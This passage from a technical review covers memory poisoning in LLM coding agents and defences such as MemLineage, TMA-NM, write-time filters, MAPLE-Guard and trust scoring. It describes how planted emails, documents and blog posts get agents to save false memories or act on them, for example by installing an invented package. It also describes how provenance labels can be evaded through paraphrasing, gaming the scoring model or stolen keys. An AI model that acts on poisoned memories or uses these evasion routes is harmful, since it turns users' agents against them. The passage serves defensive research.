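But the model and harness can't explain all the differences, because two of the studies used the same pair. OpenClaw with DeepSeek-V4-Flash stored 75.6 percent of the rules in *When Malicious Instructions Persist*, but only 8.9 percent of the false memories in the simplest handwritten emails. The rules came in documents the user supplied, and their wording resembled the user's own. The emails came from strangers through a tool and openly asked the agent to keep quiet about what it saved. Gadgil and colleagues tested GPT-5.5, among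 other models, in Codex, yet in *MemSecBench* it stored 63 to 96 percent of the malicious content, depending on the harness and memory system. Some of that content came in a user's message.

Agents therefore seem most easily fooled when they have reason to think a text was written on their user's behalf. The trained attacker's emails may work by creating the same impression. Zhang and colleagues believe their attacker learned to make a false claim look like established knowledge instead of something a stranger wrote.

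The studies also covered different kinds of memory. Gadgil and colleagues tested whether an agent would change the user's own files, such as CLAUDE.md, while the others counted content saved anywhere in the agent's store. An agent might refuse to rewrite its instructions but still save a note about something it read. *Inside the Scaffold* (2026), a comparison of coding agents' source code, found that the models in Cline and Gemini CLI write lasting instructions themselves, while Codex extracts memories from recent sessions in the background, without the agent having to decide to save anything. The results for Codex's workspace files therefore don't show how well that background process resists hostile text.

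None of the four studies reports how often Claude Code or Codex stores false memories when running its own vendor's models on coding tasks. For a developer who uses either product that way, the published percentages show that the attack is possible but are a poor guide to how likely it is.

### Noticing and removing a false memory

A user can make a hidden attack more visible by asking the agent to report what it checked and did. When Zhang and colleagues added this request to the foreground tests, the rate of fully successful attacks fell from 75.0 to 1.8 percent for OpenClaw and from 48.2 to 23.2 percent for the agent with Sonnet 4.6. OpenClaw still stored the false memory in 67.9 percent of cases, so the user had to read the report and act on it. The request also doesn't help with background tasks, where there may be no reply to read.

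Removing malicious content from a memory store can damage its legitimate entries. In *MemSecBench*, agents that had stored malicious content received a general request to repair their memory. They removed or neutralised the malicious content in 86.3 percent of cases, but kept all the entries they were supposed to keep in only 62.5 percent. They did both in 56.1 percent.

The same memory system could do well in one harness and badly in another. With A-Mem, OpenClaw achieved both goals in 88 to 93 percent of cases, while Hermes did so in 21 to 49 percent. An agent told to repair its memory has to work out which entries came from the user, and a reliable record of each entry's origin would make that easier.

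## Tracking the origin of memories: MemLineage and other defences

Motwani (2026), in *Ask, Forget, Repair*, measured how much recording each entry's origin helps to clean a poisoned store. Motwani simulated an office assistant and then retracted every document that had carried a planted entry. No planted entries remained when the store recorded origins, but when it didn't, 67 to 93 percent of the planted entries the agents had saved were still there, depending on the model.

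Such a record can also stop an attack before it does harm. If the record shows that a note came from a stranger's web page, the harness can let the agent read the note but block risky actions based on it. *MemLineage* (Ouyang and Hou, 2026) describes a memory system built around this idea.

The main difficulty is that agents use their own words to save what they read, which makes the agent the author of the note. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents*, a 2026 survey, points out that if the summary drops a source, no later check of the wording can recover it. MemLineage therefore records each entry's writer and the earlier entries it was based on.

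### The record and the rule

Each entry in MemLineage contains:

- its text, an identifier and the time of writing
- the writer, which can be the user, an agent, a tool or an outside source
- fingerprints of the original source and of the context at the time of writing
- a trust level: 0 for trusted, 1 for derived from trusted material, 2 for derived from untrusted material and 3 for external
- its parents, meaning the entries in the agent's context when it wrote this one, each with a weight from 0 to 1 for its influence
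- the writer's digital signature, which covers all the other fields

The writer makes the signature with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm who signed the entry and that nobody has changed it since. The system also keeps a log that it only adds to, so even a deletion leaves a record.

A higher trust level means a riskier entry. For a new entry c with parents p, the rule is:

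trust(c) = the highest trust(p) among parents whose weight is above τ

Only parents whose weight is above τ, a threshold the operator sets, count as having a real influence on an entry. The entry is as risky as the riskiest of these parents. If there are none, it counts as trusted.

The simplest method gives every item in the context a weight of 1. A more selective method uses a second language model to score each parent's influence.

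### From a web page to a package installation

Suppose that τ is 0.3 and a developer asks an agent how to parse the project's log files. The agent reads a blog post that recommends an invented package, `examplelog`, and saves a summary:

| Entry | Writer | Parents and weights | Trust level |
|---|---|---|---|
| The blog post | Outside source | None | 3 |
| "This project needs a log parser" | Developer | None | 0 |
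| "Use `examplelog` to parse the logs" | Agent | Blog post (0.9), developer's note (0.6) | 3 |

Both weights are above 0.3, so the summary takes the higher of 3 and 0. The agent's signature on it is valid, but that doesn't lower the level. A week later, the developer starts a new session and asks for a report on the logs:

1. The search returns the summary. MemLineage verifies the signature and puts the text into the context with a label that gives its trust level.
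2. The agent proposes to run `pip install examplelog`.
3. A program outside the model, called the gate, checks the proposal. Installing a package is on its list of sensitive actions, and the package name comes from the summary.
4. The gate blocks the installation because the summary's trust level is 3.

The operator decides what the gate does next. It can refuse, ask the developer, or remove the summary and let the agent try again. It can also replace the disputed value with one from a trusted source, such as a parser on the team's approved list. If the agent were only telling the developer that `examplelog` exists, the gate would not interfere.

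### What the experiments measured

Ouyang and Hou's main test used scripted attacks with no live model:

| Attack | No defence | Signatures only | MemLineage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entries from an unregistered writer | Succeeds | Blocked | Blocked |
| False records saved under the agent's signature | Succeeds | Succeeds | Blocked |
| Outside text that the agent summarises and saves | Succeeds | Succeeds | Blocked |

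This confirms that the software follows its own rules, but does not show how often it would face such attacks or miss them in practice. In a small test with live models, an agent summarised an outside document in one session and could act on the summary in the next. Without a defence, GPT-5.3-Codex sent an unwanted email in 5 of 20 trials and GPT-5.4 mini did so in 2 of 10. Neither model sent one with MemLineage.

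MemLineage can block an attack and still leave the user's task unfinished. Ouyang and Hou tested it in six banking scenarios with an agent set up to trust whatever its tools returned. The attack succeeded in all six without MemLineage and in none with it. When the gate could only refuse, the agent completed two of the six legitimate tasks, the same number as with no defence. It completed four when the gate could substitute trusted values supplied by the test software.

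Checking each value separately also allowed more legitimate tasks to finish than distrusting the whole context. In 13 scripted cases that mixed trusted and untrusted text, a gate that checked individual values stopped the attacker's value every time and allowed nine tasks to finish, while a gate that blocked every sensitive action allowed none to finish.

The added time is small compared with a model call, which takes hundreds of milliseconds. Writing an entry took about 0.21 milliseconds, and verifying and labelling eight retrieved entries took 0.72 milliseconds. These figures exclude the optional second model that scores the parents, which needs an extra call for every entry the agent writes.

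### How an entry can lose its label

MemLineage can protect only against the influences it records. If the agent writes a note and the system records no parent, the note counts as trusted. The same happens if an attacker gets the scoring model to rate the hostile source below the threshold.

Repeated summarising can have this effect without any trick. Suppose that the score starts at 0.9 and falls by 30 percent with each rewrite:

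0.90, 0.63, 0.44, 0.31, 0.22

With the threshold τ at 0.3, the entry stays distrusted through four rewrites. At the fifth, the weight falls below the threshold, and the entry goes from level 3 to level 0. A higher threshold therefore makes the system less strict. Ouyang and Hou offer a setting that blocks sensitive actions that are based on entries without parents, but it also blocks a reminder the user dictated, unless the user confirms it again.

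Louck (2026), in *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning*, considers this kind of tracking unsound. An attacker can use the agent's own paraphrasing to break the recorded link between a memory and its source, have a trusted tool repeat hostile text, or plant several entries that seem to confirm one another. Louck's alternative, TMA-NM, blocks the use of anything derived from an outside source for consequential actions until two independent trusted sources confirm the value or the user approves that exact action. Across eight models, no attack succeeded against TMA-NM, while attacks on the other approaches succeeded up to 68 percent of the time. The test used Louck's own implementations of those approaches. Louck also says that MemLineage never lets legitimate outside information lead to action, but MemLineage's published design allows the gate to ask the user.

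### Correct labels and sensitive actions

Both systems assume that the harness labels each source correctly on arrival. MemLineage treats the user's messages as trusted and fetched web pages as external. But developers often paste web pages into their messages, and a harness that labels the whole message as the user's would give the pasted text level 0. Other sources in coding are also hard to label, such as a README in a freshly cloned repository or a comment inside a dependency.

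Ouyang and Hou also assume that nobody has compromised the machine or stolen the keys. An installation script like the one in Cisco's attack on Claude Code runs with the developer's permissions. If it could reach the signing keys, it could sign false entries as the developer.

The list of sensitive actions is harder to define for coding agents. Ouyang and Hou's examples are file writes, money transfers, outgoing web requests and running code, but writing files and running code make up most of a coding agent's work. If every file edit counted as sensitive, an agent that had learned a function's parameters from online documentation would need approval to write the call. If only installations and network requests counted, an agent could follow planted advice to leave out a safety check, and the change would pass as an ordinary edit. The label showing where the advice came from would also stay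 in the memory store instead of being attached to the code, so the next agent would read that code as the project's own. None of the reported experiments involves writing code.

### Filters at the time of writing

A simpler defence is to inspect each entry before storing it, which requires no history. Gao, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *MemPoison*, tested such filters on 1,227 cases with ten older models, including GPT-5. The cases cover three kinds of attack:

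- **Direct:** one entry is harmful by itself, such as a false address for a company's server.
- **Split:** several entries look harmless separately but mislead the agent when it retrieves them together.
- **Dormant:** an entry has no effect until a particular situation arises, such as the monthly financial report.

The table gives the percentage of cases in which the agent did what the attacker wanted:

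| Defence | Direct | Split | Dormant | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.4 | 51.7 | 76.7 | 62.6 |
| Consistency check before storing | 4.8 | 22.5 | 27.8 | 20.1 |
| Language model as judge before storing | 12.1 | 22.4 | 19.2 | 17.8 |
| Ranking by source reliability at retrieval | 43.7 | 17.0 | 71.8 | 52.4 |
| Several defences combined | 3.9 | 11.6 | 14.2 | 10.7 |

Gao and colleagues conclude that filters are much less effective against attacks that aren't direct. This is true of the consistency check, which prevented 89 percent of the direct attacks that would otherwise have succeeded, but only 56 percent of split ones and 64 percent of dormant ones. It is only partly true of the model judge, which prevented 73 percent of direct attacks, 57 percent of split ones and 75 percent of dormant ones. The judge may often catch dormant instructions because they are already visible when the agent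 saves them. Split attacks are harder for both filters because each fragment looks harmless.

Filters can also miss plain false statements. *Utility Under Attack* (Karunanidhi, 2026) added 360 of them to stored conversations, such as the wrong number of playlists for a user. A filter that caught 83 percent of indirect prompt injections rejected none of them. The false statements made up about 1.2 percent of the store, but the share of questions answered correctly fell from 85 to 30 percent.

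This seems to conflict with the consistency check's success against direct attacks. The results probably differ because a consistency check can compare a new claim with existing entries, while Karunanidhi's filter examined only the new text. But a strict check might also reject correct updates. If a codebase has moved from `make` to Bazel, a note saying so contradicts the old note, and the check might keep the stale entry.

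### MAPLE-Guard and shared memory

*MAPLE-Guard* (Xiong, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) protects memory shared between agents by checking each entry at four points: when an agent writes it, when an agent retrieves it, when it moves from private to shared memory, and when another agent uses it. Fixed rules calculate a risk score from eight signals, and the entry's origin and history make up 44 percent of the weight.

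The risk limit is lower for sharing than for private use. Retrieval stops at a risk score of 0.48 and sharing at 0.34, so an agent might keep using its own note with a score of 0.40 but couldn't share it.

In the main tests, attackers controlled three of eight agents. MAPLE-Guard's best results came from simulated app tasks with Qwen3.5-122B, where the success rate rose from 42.5 to 99.8 percent. Its results were much weaker with Gemma 4 31B on a benchmark of attacks through tools, where it reached 33.3 percent, compared with 60.5 percent for PIGuard, a detector of injected text.

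Using the same risk score for both setups, Xiong and colleagues also found that success was 88.4 percent with all four checks and 65.0 percent with the retrieval check alone. In a separate test on long conversation histories, removing the check on sharing lowered success the most, from 73.6 to 60.0 percent.

These results depend on knowing the right answers. After each task, the software raises the trust level of the memories an agent used if the benchmark marked the answer correct, and lowers it if not. Without that feedback, the 88.4 percent fell to 67.7 percent. A software team could use test results instead, but code that follows an outdated convention can still pass every test.

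With no attack under way, MAPLE-Guard changed success rates by between −1.5 and +7.0 percentage points, so its cost to ordinary work was low.

### SuperLocalMemory's trust scores

Bhardwaj (2026), in *SuperLocalMemory*, scores the writers in a shared store. Each agent has a trust score, and the system blocks an agent from writing or deleting entries when its score falls below 0.3. After each signal about the agent's behaviour, the score changes as follows:

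new score = old score + δ / (1 + 0.01n)

Here n is the number of signals so far, and δ ranges from +0.02 for a low error rate to −0.03 for flagged content. Bad behaviour lowers the score more than good behaviour raises it, and the score changes more slowly as the record grows.

Bhardwaj simulated groups of ten agents with 200 operations each. Honest agents ended with a score of about 0.95, while an agent that wrote false entries throughout ended with 0.05. In another simulation, an agent behaved well for 100 operations and then turned malicious, and its score fell from 0.90 to 0.25. However, the simulations used a different formula from the one above, with a starting score of 0.667 instead of 1.0.

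By the formula above, an agent that received the largest penalty for every write would be blocked only after 27 writes. If it had first collected 100 good marks and scores can't exceed 1, blocking it would take 53 penalised writes. A write is also penalised only if something recognises it as bad, and in Karunanidhi's test the filter recognised none of the bad writes.

Scoring the agent that wrote a note also doesn't help much when an honest agent with an excellent record reads one hostile page and saves one false note. MemLineage would trace the note to the page.

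Trust features can also fail without anyone noticing. *SuperLocalMemory 4.0* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) reports that a later feature, meant to make the system forget untrusted entries sooner, never had any effect. The code looked for its data in the wrong database table and raised no error.

### A valid signature on a stale note

Provenance shows where an entry came from, which is only indirect evidence that it is true. The table applies MemLineage's rule to four invented entries:

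| Entry | Origin | Correct now? | Action based on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Run `make test`" | A colleague, two years ago | No, stale | Allowed |
| "This function never returns `None`" | The agent's misreading of trusted code | No, wrong from the start | Allowed |
| "Install `examplelog`" | An attacker's blog post | No, planted | Blocked |
| "Upgrade this library to fix a security flaw" | A public security notice | Yes | Blocked until someone approves it |

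The colleague's note passes every check because the colleague wrote it and nobody has altered it. Catching this error requires comparing the note with the project, as Copilot's citation check and executable tests try to do.

The list of parents can still help with stale entries, because a team that learns a document is out of date can use the list to find every note derived from it. *Memories That Outlive Their Reasons* (2026) describes a related design, in which the memory stores what each conclusion depends on so the agent can tell when those reasons no longer hold. In the paper's main test, this design was nearly as safe as rechecking everything and needed 37 percent fewer checks.

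### When useful knowledge can't lead to action

Much of what a coding agent needs comes from public sources, and a defence that distrusts all of them can make the store useless. Karunanidhi tested a search that adds a bonus for trusted sources to each entry's similarity score. Similarity had a weight of 0.45 and trust a weight of 0.35, and trusted entries scored 0.7 for trust while untrusted ones scored 0. To rank first, an untrusted entry therefore needed a lead in similarity of more than:

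0.35 × 0.7 / 0.45 ≈ 0.54

Hardly any entry has such a lead. Even without any attack, accuracy fell from 85.8 to 4.2 percent when the right answers came from untrusted sources. With a lower weight for trust, the required lead was 0.175, but planted entries worded like the question gained 0.32, so the defence had no effect. Karunanidhi suggests capping the share of untrusted entries in the results instead, but has not tested this.

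Distrusting everything the agent has seen also causes false alarms. *Ghost in the Agent* (2026) includes 140 cases in which untrusted text did not influence the agent's action. Fides, a system that tracks labels while an agent plans, flagged 94 of them. NeuroTaint, which tries to judge whether the text actually influenced the action, flagged one. But in 14 other cases, where several sources covered the same topic, NeuroTaint raised a false alarm every time and Fides did so in nine.

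Asking the user is a compromise, and Motwani measured its drawbacks with six current models. Without a defence, planted entries led to a wrong action in 2 to 93 percent of cases, depending on the model. Showing the model a label for each entry's origin reduced this to 0 or 1 percent for four models, but only to 15 percent for GPT-6.1 Terra and 67 percent for Llama 4 Maverick. When software outside the model enforced the labels, an attack succeeded only if the simulated user approved it.

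With enforcement on and no attacker, every model completed 86 percent of requests correctly without involving the user, compared with 89 to 100 percent with enforcement off. The user had to confirm each outside fact once, the first time an action depended on it, so the number of prompts depends on how many different outside facts an agent uses. There were 15 such facts in the 105 requests, which accounts for the other 14 percent. A coding agent working with several unfamiliar libraries might need dozens of confirmations in an afternoon, and a developer who gets that many prompts may stop reading them. When Motwani's simulated user approved half of the bad requests, attacks on Llama succeeded 15 percent of the time.

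In Motwani's design, an approved fact counts as the user's own statement and no longer expires. If the fact describes a library that later changes, the agent keeps an outdated entry with the user's full authority.
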